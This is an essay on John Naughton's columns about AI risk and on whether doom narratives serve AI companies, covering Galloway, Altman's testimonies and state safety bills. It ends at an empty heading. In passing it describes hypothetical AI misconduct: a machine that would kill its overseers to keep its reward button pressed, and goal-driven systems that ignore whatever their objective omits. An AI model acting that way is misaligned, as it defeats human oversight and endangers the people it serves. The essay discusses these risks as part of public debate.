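# John Naughton's Observer columns and the argument that AI doom narratives serve the industry

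## Naughton's columns on AI before ChatGPT, 2018–2022

John Naughton is a Cambridge academic who has long written a technology column for the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. When he wrote *When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"* (2015) for the website Edge, he was a senior research fellow at the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities and director of the press fellowship programme at Wolfson College. He also keeps a blog, Memex 1.1, where he links to his columns and comments on what he reads. By 2022 he was sending it out as a free email every weekday.

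Writers on AI cite Naughton for the view that talk of an AI apocalypse, amplified by the media, serves technology companies and distracts from harms that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and badly paid data work. The self-interest charge is that AI companies gain from warnings that their technology could end humanity, and the distraction charge is that concern about extinction takes attention and policy effort away from present harms. A person can accept either charge without the other. Both concern the effects of doom narratives (public talk that presents advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction), not whether those narratives are true. Much of the argument came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Naughton had been writing about AI for years by then, and in those earlier columns the companies are mostly promoting optimism about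 it.

### Good's ultra-intelligent machine

The fear concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a 2018 column, which he posted on his blog as *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, Naughton introduces the idea through I. J. Good, a mathematician who broke codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good began to think about an "ultra-intelligent" machine, one that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Naughton draws his readers' attention to that condition with the words "Note the proviso."

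His quotation omits a step in Good's argument. In the longer passage, which appears in the sceptical essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Good observes that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at all such activities could design a better machine than they could. That machine could do the same again, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. If each machine can build a better one, people may have little time to find out whether the proviso holds. That is why the subject comes up as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

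### An early version of the distraction charge

In the 2015 essay, Naughton treated the danger as real but remote. He wanted an assistant that could answer a question about Robert Nozick's theory of the state roughly as well as an average graduate student, but his dictation software transcribed "Bruno Latour" as "Banana till". He wrote that thinking machines should probably bother him. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares AI progress to a train that may not stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station", and said Bostrom was right.

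Three years later he had less patience with the topic. In his column of 25 February 2018, which he posted as *Managing the future that's already here* (2018), he complained that public discussion of AI always turns to superintelligent machines, which he said had been predicted to be 20 to 50 years away ever since people first worried about them. He repeated a joke by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he worries about superintelligence the way he worries about overpopulation on Mars. "That seems about right to me," Naughton added. He also defined superintelligent machines as ones with human-level general intelligence. This is a much lower bar than Good's, and it leaves out the point he had granted to Bostrom, that human level is only a stage on the way to greater intelligence.

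The passage most relevant to the later dispute comes further down in the text that the Guardian (2018) carried online. Naughton wrote that "if one were a conspiracy theorist", one might ask whether someone had deliberately orchestrated the obsession with a speculative future. The aim would be to divert attention from the less advanced but very powerful AI that a handful of corporations already control, with security agencies in occasional supporting roles. Naughton thus set out most of the distraction argument well before ChatGPT, but only as a hypothetical. He named no orchestrator and offered no evidence that one existed. The company talk he did describe was boosterism, with Google's chief executive burbling about "AI everywhere".

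Naughton's concerns about AI covered future harms as well as present ones. The work he recommended included the 2017 report of AI Now, a New York University institute that studies the social effects of AI, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which 26 experts forecast how criminals and hostile states might use the technology. He feared what people would do with AI and thought little of the idea that AI would do something by itself, a contrast reflected in the newspaper's headline, *Don't worry about AI going bad – the minds behind it are the danger* (2018).

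*Magical thinking and AI*, another Naughton column apparently from the same year, criticises both enthusiasts who think AI is the most important thing since the wheel and pessimists who think the first superintelligent machine will wipe out humanity. Naughton wrote that in both camps, the less people know about the technology, the stronger their convictions seem to be.

### Corporations as superintelligent machines

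In "Rule by robots is easy to imagine", the 2018 column that opens with Good, Naughton asks how long Good's machine will take to build and what living with it, or under it, would be like. His answer to the first question is "longer than you think". He says people already know the answer to the second, even before anyone has built the machine, because corporations are superintelligent machines and people have been living with them since about 1600.

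He made the comparison most fully when he returned to it in December 2021. A corporation, he argued, has one overriding objective, to maximise shareholder value, and will pursue it whatever the damage to society, democracy or the planet. The combined intelligence of its staff dwarfs that of any ordinary person and often that of a government; it has immense wealth, and it can outlive everyone who works for it. His example was Facebook. In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, one of its senior executives, wrote in a memo that connecting people justified all the company's work on growth, including questionable ways of importing users' contacts and whatever it might one day have to do in China.

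Others had made the comparison earlier. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, starts from a thought experiment about a machine that humans reward by pressing a button. The machine behaves well until it has enough power to kill them and keep the button pressed. The blogger argues that the world already has such a machine, a marketplace of firms devoted to profit, but also credits that marketplace with adding a lot of value. In a 2017 talk, *Dude you broke the Future*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI" and used their history to guess how computer-based AI might develop.

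Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, went further in an article for BuzzFeed the same year. He argued that Silicon Valley capitalists imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they do business ruthlessly themselves, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". His claim about their motives differs from the charge of self-interest because he describes them as deceiving themselves, whether or not they profit from it.

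### The narrative he attacked in 2019 was optimistic

In January 2019 Naughton wrote about where the public gets its ideas about AI. The column, which he posted as *Media credulity and AI hype*, is the closest he came before ChatGPT to arguing that the media amplify a story that suits the industry. The story in this case is optimistic. In his parody, the tech giants admit to odd glitches on the way to a glorious future, promise that AI will be good for humanity on balance, mention that nobody can stop it, and tell the public not to fret because they take ethics very seriously. Naughton described the mix as one part fact, "three parts self-serving corporate cant" and one part fantasy. The parody includes no apocalypse, and his complaint was that companies were telling people not to worry, so citing the column to show that they profit from fear of extinction gets his argument backwards.

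Naughton took his evidence about the media from a study published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford on 13 December 2018. In *An industry-led debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives, ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Industry also supplied a third of the sources, nearly twice academia's share and six times the government's. Naughton called the study "a terrific piece of work" in a blog post titled *How our view of AI is skewed by industry hype*.

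The institute describes that second figure in two different ways. Its press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, says a third of articles relied on industry sources, and Naughton copied that wording onto his blog. A later article from the institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, says industry accounted for 33% of the unique sources in the coverage. The two measures differ because one article can quote several people and one chief executive can appear in many articles. The later wording fits the study's abstract better, since the abstract also counts sources. Naughton's argument holds in either case because it rests mainly on the 60% figure.

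The study gives much less support to the claim that the press was spreading doom. In a companion analysis, the same team found that British coverage tended to build up expectations of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. He was already warning about superintelligence, so some of those articles may have discussed catastrophe, but the figure doesn't distinguish coverage of his warnings from coverage of his cars. Brennen and colleagues also found that left-leaning outlets highlighted discrimination and other ethical issues. So in 2018, at least, part of the press regularly covered some of the harms that doom narratives supposedly crowd out, though this isn't evidence about coverage after ChatGPT.

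### The answer to Stuart Russell

By the end of 2021 Naughton was treating warnings about AI more sympathetically. His column of 25 December discussed the first of that year's Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual radio talks, given by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Naughton thought Russell an inspired choice because he both co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and believes that the field's present approach is profoundly dangerous. Naughton did not mention his own earlier rule that conviction about AI goes with ignorance of it, to which Russell is a clear exception.

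Russell's argument is about the goals researchers give machines. They count a machine as intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goal. This is probably fine in a laboratory, but outside it, people cannot write down everything they want. A self-driving car, for example, has to balance speed against the law, comfort, politeness, and the safety of its passengers and any sheep on the road, and engineers have found it extraordinarily difficult to specify how. A very capable machine with an incomplete goal may disregard whatever the goal leaves out. Naughton accepts this diagnosis, but adds that the big technology companies do not seem troubled by it and go on developing single-minded machines and installing them at critical points in society. He then applies the diagnosis to the companies themselves, which he treats as machines of the same kind.

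Naughton repeats the joke about Mars in this column but no longer endorses it. He cites it as an example of how the tech industry and AI researchers deride Russell's fear as implausible and alarmist. By his own account, the industry was still mocking the doom narrative in December 2021, which companies would be unlikely to do if they were using it as marketing. Companies can change their position, and Naughton wrote his columns from 2023 onwards in different circumstances, but the earlier ones give the self-interest charge very little support.

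Russell had also made the corporate comparison but drew a different lesson. According to a summary of the first lecture, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, he said that people have called corporations "profit-maximising algorithms" and that it is silly to blame corporations, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". Naughton's column describes the problem but offers no remedy. Russell's remedy for machines was to stop building in fixed goals. In the fourth lecture, BBC Radio 4's *AI: A Future for Humans* (2021), he proposed machines that know they do not know what people really want.

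The two men were closer on timing. Russell told his audience that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI", Herald Scotland reported, but he also warned that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of 1933, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Naughton was more reassured by how far off such AI seemed. On 5 January 2022, in a blog entry now on the same page as his column *Why the climate-wrecking craze for crypto art really is beyond satire*, he recommended the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected progress to be even slower than he had thought in 2018. Naughton agreed with Brooks about the "ludicrous hype" around large language models. ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, came out later that year. The hype may still have been ludicrous, but the prediction that progress would take "longer than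 you think" looks like the weakest part of what Naughton wrote in these years.

### Whether the analogy can replace the worry

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) had already attacked the corporate comparison in its most ambitious form in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a reply to Chiang rather than Naughton. He grants the likeness, since evolution optimises for reproduction, politics for electability and capitalism for money, and a superintelligent machine would be one more optimiser that could know what people value without caring. Facebook in a sense knows that people enjoy friendships offline, because it consists of "human subunits" who know it, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. Alexander rejects the conclusion that fear of machines is therefore absurd. He compares it to arguing that, because fusion power plants would resemble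 stars, stars are the real fusion plants and the other kind will never exist.

He is equally critical of the diagnosis of projection, which he says a clever writer can make of any belief. He also thinks Chiang has the history wrong. The worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and scientists and philosophers such as Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

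Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One, komponisto, argued in the comments that Chiang's subject was capitalism, and that calling capitalism dangerous in the way billionaires think AI is dangerous implies nothing about whether AI is safe. Another reader quoted a line in which Chiang does address AI itself, arguing that superintelligence is so vague a notion that it could take almost any form, including a harmless mathematician absorbed in proofs. That argument is weak, because if superintelligence could take any form, there is no particular reason to expect a safe one.

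Naughton's comparison of corporations to superintelligent AI is milder than Chiang's. In 2021 he used it to tell readers who do not expect superintelligence in their lifetimes that they already live with something like it. Alexander's objection applies only when the comparison is used to replace worry about AI with worry about corporations. Naughton's 2018 column comes close to doing this, because it treats superintelligent AI as a distant prospect and then discusses companies.

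The substitution leaves out what keeps corporations in check. They consist of people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter; the public knows about Bosworth's memo because somebody leaked it. They can act only as fast as those people can meet and decide. Governments can fine them, regulate them or break them up, and have had four centuries to learn how. Good's machine would have none of these constraints unless somebody built them in. It could also redesign itself, a step that Naughton's quotation skips, and no company can make itself far cleverer in a week and then do it again. If corporations still do the damage Naughton describes despite these constraints, an equally single-minded machine without them ought to worry him more.

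Naughton could reply that the damage done by firms is on record while the machine remains hypothetical, so people with limited attention should focus on the firms first. That is a reasonable view about priorities, but it doesn't show that the risk from machines is any smaller. The two dangers may not be separate. Another of Alexander's commenters, yodelyak, pointed out that the most likely builders of a superintelligent machine are companies that put money first, which makes the faults of capitalism part of the risk from AI. Naughton wrote about both the single-minded firms and the single-minded machines they were developing in his December 2021 column, but he used the firms mainly to change the subject from the machines.

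## What Naughton wrote about AI risk from 2023 onwards

At the start of May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google, where he had worked for ten years, so that he could speak freely about where AI was heading. Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots. He told the *New York Times* that his immediate worry was an internet so full of fake pictures, videos and news that ordinary people would not know what was true. He also said he no longer thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away.

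Naughton (2023), in *Careful what you wish for*, compared the news of Hinton's departure to a grenade lobbed into a "febrile anthill" of researchers and corporations. He opened with Hinton's own reason for leaving and accepted it without question. In a passage he later reprinted in his newsletter, he called Hinton a truly remarkable figure and described his family tree, which includes George Boole, whose logic underpins digital computing, and a cousin who worked on the first atomic bomb.

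In this column, Naughton attributed the madness to the tech industry, writing that companies were having another bout of "irrational exuberance", like the recent one over cryptocurrencies. He contrasted them with the more than 27,000 people, many of them knowledgeable about the technology, who had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. As in his 2019 column on media hype, he portrayed the companies as the enthusiasts. The warning came from a man who felt he had to leave one of those companies to give it, so the column is poor support for the idea that warnings about AI are a sales pitch.

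Naughton also no longer sounded sure that superintelligence was remote. In a newsletter of 14 April 2023, he quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who said that scientists disagreed about whether there was any path to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), and that "no-one knows yet". Naughton commented, "That just about sums it up." In the 19 April issue, he described societies as playing with generative AI "like cheerful imbeciles", but there he was warning about a flood of addictive machine-made content.

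### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee. He told it that government regulation would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models, and suggested licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. When a senator pressed him for specifics, he proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, along with safety standards and independent audits. He also said that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers.

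Extinction hardly came up. Altman had written years earlier that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out that line and then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer.

Naughton's column on the hearing, *When the tech boys start asking for new regulations, you know something's up*, came out four days later. He began with Marx's quip that history repeats itself, first as tragedy and then as farce, and said the order was now reversed. The farce had been Mark Zuckerberg explaining to a senator that Facebook made its money from advertising. Naughton called Altman's appearance the tragedy, by which he meant a disaster you can see coming but can't stop.

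Naughton called Altman's request a cunning strategic move, a plea for help, or both. Altman might be trying to lock in OpenAI's lead, since regulation often strengthens whichever company is already dominant, as it did with the telephone company AT&T. Or he might be admitting that the industry was already out of control and that he saw bad things ahead.

Naughton's column offers two readings of Altman's request for regulation, as a ploy or as a sincere plea for help, and people who cite it for the self-interest charge tend to need only the first. Naughton plainly leans towards the ploy, as his headline does, but his evidence for it is circumstantial. He pointed out that Meta had been running advertisements in favour of new internet laws, and that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had just said on television that nobody in government could get AI rules right, whereas industry roughly could.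 Naughton compared this to foxes bidding for contracts to design henhouses. These examples give a reason to suspect any chief executive who asks for regulation, but they don't show what Altman's own motives were.

The suspicion is also about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A company can attempt this without mentioning the end of the world, as Altman mostly did at this hearing.

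Naughton went on to predict that the industry's next ploy would be to plead that worries about AI were all hypothetical and concerned the future. He called that baloney, because social media had already shown how such technology undermines democratic institutions, and he put the chance that AI would leave the important elections of 2024 untouched at precisely zero. He added that chatbots would deepen loneliness among the young. Blumenthal had said that Congress should act before the threats became real, and Naughton disagreed only with the word "before". He therefore wanted attention on present harms, but he expected companies to divert it by playing AI's dangers down, which is the opposite of the distraction charge.

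### Galloway's argument

A month later, on 19 June 2023, Naughton's newsletter carried in full the argument that people usually credit to him, but the words were Scott Galloway's. Galloway teaches marketing at New York University, and Naughton had already quoted him on loneliness in the column about Altman. Naughton recommended Galloway's essay, introduced it as being about "the nauseating hypocrisy of the AI-bros", copied out several paragraphs and added, "Spot on. Do read it."

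Galloway (2023), in *Techno-Narcissism*, observed that many of the people warning most loudly of doom were those who had created AI. He argued that visions of sentient machines wiping out humanity were using up "all the oxygen" in the conversation, and that this served the developers of non-sentient AI in several ways, most simply by bringing them attention. A half-famous engineer who wants to be more famous can do no better than tell reporters he has invented something that could destroy the world. Reporters will cover the claim because, Galloway thinks, the media's real bias is towards spectacle rather than left or right.

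Galloway next argued that established companies would like the government to suppress new rivals, and that fear gives it a reason to. His example was Altman's testimony from a month earlier. He read the proposed agency as a body that would decide, with OpenAI's help, who could compete with OpenAI. He cited the antitrust scholar Tim Wu, a former White House adviser, who said that licensing regimes kill competition in most places they operate.

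The last step is the subtlest and does not depend on anyone winning a licence. If catastrophe is an inevitable result of progress, nobody in particular is to blame for it. Galloway said the "techno-catastrophists" want the coming damage to be seen as something other than the result of their own actions. He compared this to the devil's trick of persuading people that he does not exist. He thought the real risks were the technology industry's incentives and amorality, and the public's continuing failure to regulate it.

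This last claim describes some of its targets poorly. People who ask for a pause, or for a regulator with the power to stop them, are saying that the outcome can be changed. The claim better describes executives who say AI might kill everyone and carry on building it, a fatalism similar to what Naughton had mocked in his 2019 parody. Neither Galloway nor Naughton offered much evidence that doom talk has won companies any of these advantages.

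Naughton's extract began partway through Galloway's essay. Just before that, Galloway had been as rude about the optimists, who write articles on why AI will save the world, as about the catastrophists, who warn of extinction, calling the two groups "two covers of the same song". He had also conceded that AI was a huge breakthrough and that the stakes were high. Readers of the newsletter saw his concession that "we should not ignore the dangers of AI" but not his attack on the optimists, so they read a more one-sided argument than he had made.

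Naughton added an unqualified endorsement and the word "hypocrisy". That accusation was stronger than the one he made in May, when he allowed that Altman might be frightened.

Naughton also did not say how the argument applied to Hinton, who helped to create AI and was outspoken in predicting doom. Hinton fits Galloway's description of the "tortured genius at the center of the plot", yet Naughton had taken him at his word six weeks earlier. One could reconcile the two positions by saying that Hinton had left Google while Altman still ran OpenAI, so only Altman stood to gain from a licensing regime. That distinction would answer the point about competition but not the one about fame, and Naughton did not draw it at the time.

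### Data workers, and other worries of 2023

A week later, in the issue of 26 June 2023, Naughton recommended a report by the journalist Josh Dzieza on the people who label data for AI systems. Dzieza began with a Kenyan graduate called Joe, who trained hundreds of others in Nairobi to do this work at home. The workers could not tell anyone about their projects, which had names like Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst, and rarely knew what they were for. Most knew their employer only as Remotasks. It was a subsidiary of Scale AI, a data company whose customers included OpenAI and the US military, but neither firm's website mentioned the other.

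Naughton called this the "dark underbelly" of the technology and compared it to social media, where people in poorer countries keep the output clean for "tender Western eyes". It is one of the clearest examples of a present harm in his writing on AI, but he did not blame doom narratives for hiding it. The passage he quoted from Dzieza does not mention extinction. It attributes the workers' invisibility to the secrecy of the companies that buy the data, and contrasts it with public concern about the jobs that chatbots might automate. Naughton did not connect this item to his endorsement of Galloway the previous week, although together they would support the argument that doom narratives distract from present harms.

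On 22 September 2023, Naughton also recommended "three remarkable essays" by the economist Sam Hammond to anyone who wanted a sense of what lay ahead. In the first, Hammond imagines cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothing. Society could get used to nakedness, line its buildings and underwear with lead, or set up a powerful state to police the glasses. It could not rely on everyone choosing not to use them, because each person would be better off with a pair even if all preferred a world without them. The glasses stand for AI, and they illustrate a problem with how people would use it.

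In his Observer column that weekend, Naughton wrote that everyone seemed to agree that language models generate convincing sentences without understanding them. Hinton, however, thought the models did understand. Naughton also reported that the comfort people had taken from the models' apparent lack of understanding "didn't last long", because experimenters kept finding abilities nobody had expected.

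### Hinton and Altman in October 2024

Hinton shared the Nobel prize in physics in October 2024. Naughton wrote in the 9 October issue that the news had made his day. He had followed Hinton's work for years, had recently had a long lunch with him, and called him "the exact opposite of a noxious, bumptious tech bro". By then Hinton had spent well over a year warning in public that AI might wipe out humanity. Naughton praised Hinton's character and persistence, which doesn't mean he agreed with the warnings, but the praise is hard to reconcile with a general belief that scientists issue them for fame.

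Two days later, on Friday 11 October 2024, he wrote that Altman had overtaken Zuckerberg as the most dangerous man in the tech industry. He was provoked by Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age", which promised boundless prosperity and said superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Naughton recommended a "magnificent blast" against it in the *Atlantic* by Dave Karpf, who studies political communication. Karpf argued that Silicon Valley has told this kind of story since the dot-com boom, always with humankind on the verge of a breakthrough. The technologies never quite work out as promised, but the stories keep regulators and ordinary people on the sidelines while investors and entrepreneurs build empires.

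In the issue of Monday 7 October 2024, Naughton had recommended an essay by Rob Nelson, a writer on AI, that made a similar argument. Nelson wrote that Altman's predictions and the outrage of his critics distract the public from more sober work on AI. He borrowed Karpf's line that OpenAI's business model is less ChatGPT than "stories about what ChatGPT might one day become".

Both pieces make charges of self-interest and distraction, and Naughton endorsed them warmly, but the story they object to is about abundance. Galloway's doom-mongers also invite the government in to shut out their rivals, whereas Karpf's salesmen keep it away. A company could do one and then the other as its interests changed, and Altman was less keen on licensing by the time he testified again in 2025. But the two arguments need different evidence, so Karpf's should not be counted as support for Galloway's.

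### Whether his view moved

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Naughton's newsletters from 15 to 24 September, around its release, do not mention it. On 19 September he recommended a different AI book, by the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy. Naughton liked it for going to the root of "two existential problems" that AI poses for democratic societies, namely who benefits from it and who decides how to use it. He used "existential" to refer to power rather than human survival.

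Ownership and manipulation remained central to his writing in 2026. In his Observer column of 20 February, which he linked to in the issue of Monday 2 March, he discussed a paper by two Cambridge researchers, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn. They expect a market in signals of what people intend to do, from buying cinema tickets to voting. Companies would collect these signals through conversations with chatbots.

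The same newsletter shows a change in how he treated AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Naughton called this "a very good reason for supporting Anthropic" and said he had paid for Claude almost from the outset. On 16 March 2026 he told readers to delete ChatGPT and recommended another essay by Galloway, who now praised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for standing up for "humanity, safety, and the rule of law".

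Amodei builds AI and warns that it could be catastrophic, and in May 2023 he signed the same one-sentence statement about extinction risk as Altman. On a strict reading of "Techno-Narcissism", he ought to be a suspect. Galloway and Naughton could still praise him without giving up the earlier argument, since a man can exaggerate one danger and behave well about another. But by this point Naughton was judging companies by what they did when they had something to lose, which is a better test than whether they talk about doom. Anthropic had also refused uses where the danger came from what people would do with AI, and Naughton had always taken that kind of danger seriously.

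His attitude to what AI might do by itself changed more. The issue of 13 April 2026 led with a piece on Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and described it as "alarmingly good at hacking". On 26 June 2026, Naughton recommended a video by the mathematician Hannah Fry about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He called it the best explanation he had seen of why they might be both the smartest and the "most worrying things we've ever invented". He wrote that the video had made him think because he had downloaded OpenClaw, a program for running such agents, but had held back from using it.

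In 2018 the headline on his column told readers not to worry about AI going bad. His caution about agents is a real change from that, but it is far from a prediction of extinction. When he wrote about human survival, in the issue of 29 April 2026, he ranked governing AI among the biggest problems societies will face, "assuming we survive climate catastrophe".

### Kenan Malik's version

Some of what readers remember as Naughton's view is closer to that of Kenan Malik, another Observer columnist. Malik argued in June 2023, November 2023 and March 2024 that fear of the machines is a way of evading questions about the people who own and use them. The November column, *AI doesn't cause harm by itself. We should worry about the people who control it*, followed the week in which OpenAI's board sacked and reinstated Altman. Malik wrote that a few people already exercise power at the expense of the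 majority, and that technology helps them consolidate it. He argued that it suits them to present problems as technological rather than social, and as future rather than present. He dismissed fears of extinction as fantasy.

This is a more direct distraction argument than anything Naughton himself wrote. His nearest equivalent is the 2018 remark about what a conspiracy theorist might suspect. From 2023 onwards, his own words support the claims that tech bosses who ask for regulation are probably up to something, that the threats from AI are already here, and that the "AI-bros" are hypocrites. Galloway made the claim that doom talk serves the companies, with the media's help, and Naughton endorsed it once, in two words. Malik's dismissal of extinction should not be attributed to Naughton, who had agreed with Evans two months before praising Galloway that nobody yet knew whether machines would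 reach even human level.

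## Do warnings of extinction serve AI companies?

Galloway described three ways AI companies gain from warnings of extinction: the warnings advertise a product's power, invite licensing that shuts out rivals, and spare its makers the blame for any harm. People who accuse the companies of self-interest start from these gains and usually conclude that companies give the warnings because of them, and that the public should therefore discount the danger. Neither conclusion follows. A locksmith gains from reports of burglary, but that does not show that he spreads them or that people should discount the risk of burglary.

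### How a licence can pay for itself

A large AI company could sensibly ask for a licence requirement even if it thought the danger was imaginary. Suppose a licence costs £10m a year in audits and lawyers, whatever the size of the applicant. A firm with revenue of £1bn would spend 1% of it on the licence, while a firm with revenue of £10m would have to spend all of it and would close. If the large firm then gained enough customers to raise its revenue by 2%, it would take in an extra £20m a year, twice what the licence costs.

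Licensing gives a large firm an advantage only if its smaller rivals pay the same. If a licence costs £10m and the regulator exempts small firms, only the large firm pays, so the licence helps its rivals. When Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, he proposed a capability threshold and said small companies should be exempt, which weakens the suspicion that he wanted to hold back competitors. But the threshold could still protect OpenAI, because it would eventually apply to any challenger good enough to compete with it.

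### The replies of 2023

One reply is that the worry is older than the companies. Good described his ultra-intelligent machine in 1965, half a century before OpenAI was founded. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016. So the companies did not invent the fear to market themselves, but they could still have benefited from it. In the same essay, Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. He offers this as evidence that good behaviour spreads through an industry, but he is also admitting that a reputation for taking the danger seriously has commercial value.

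Another reply is that people outside the industry gave the same warning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did Hinton, who had just left Google, and academics such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who were not selling chatbots. The statement did not mention licences or any other policy. Academics have interests too, including fame, which Galloway thought was a motive, but OpenAI's revenue cannot explain why the professors signed. Their signatures are weaker evidence of the executives' motives, because the executives may have signed for different reasons.

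The most general reply is that a motive can make a claim uninformative but does not make it false. Suppose, for example, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. A chief executive who profits from the warning would give it with 90% probability whether or not the danger were real, so hearing it should leave the reader at 10%. Now suppose that a researcher has to give up a well-paid job to give the same warning. Perhaps 30% of such people would speak out if the danger were real, and 5% if it were not, because some people are sincerely mistaken or want attention. The warning is then six times as likely if the danger is real, which raises the reader's odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%.

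The numbers are invented, but two conclusions don't depend on them. First, the executive's warning should not lower the reader's estimate below 10%, though people who dismiss such warnings as self-interested often lower it in practice. Second, a speaker who gives something up to issue a warning mainly shows that he believes it, and his belief is evidence about AI only to the extent that he is in a position to know. Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence that he believes his warnings, and he is well placed to know. The equivalent test for the companies is whether they accepted burdens that a firm merely talking about danger would have avoided, and their record on regulation is the obvious place to look.

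### Altman's second testimony

Two years after asking for licensing, Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a record of the hearing, shows that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set standards for AI, he said he didn't think the industry needed it, though it could help. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

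Senators had called this hearing to discuss how to beat China. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations*, Goldman (2025) noted that Altman barely mentioned safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. She added that about half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales.

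This counts somewhat against the theory that warnings of doom were meant to bring about licensing. By May 2025 more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI had a far larger position to protect than in 2023 and could more easily have paid for a licence, so if it wanted regulation to keep rivals out, it should have been pushing harder for it.

This is at least as hard to reconcile with the theory that Altman meant what he said in 2023. The models had become more capable, which by his own account made oversight more necessary. He could reasonably answer that American rules don't bind Chinese companies, but that was equally true in 2023.

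A more mundane explanation, that Altman told each group of senators roughly what they were inclined to hear, fits both hearings. In 2023 they were worried and regulation looked likely, so it made sense to help design it. In 2025 the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was attacking even voluntary standards. This explanation still involves self-interest, but the company's position followed the politics, whereas Galloway argued that the companies were frightening the politicians.

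### State bills and campaign money

California had already provided a good test. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100m to train to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them if they caused a catastrophe. The threshold exempted nearly every start-up, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before a catastrophe, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. It is odd that three large companies fought the first serious American bill on the danger they had warned of, whether they had given those warnings to obtain rules or because they were afraid.

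In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says the legislature had weakened the bill by dropping safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version. He also opposed an attempt in Congress that year to block state regulation of AI without creating federal rules to replace it. A more recent proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI.

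Political spending split along similar lines. Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100m from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more regulation. Given this split, it makes little sense to ask what "the industry" gains from doom narratives. Most of the large firms have resisted regulation since 2023 and talk of extinction is mainly a nuisance to them, so the charge of self-interest has to be about Anthropic.

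### Anthropic's draft bill

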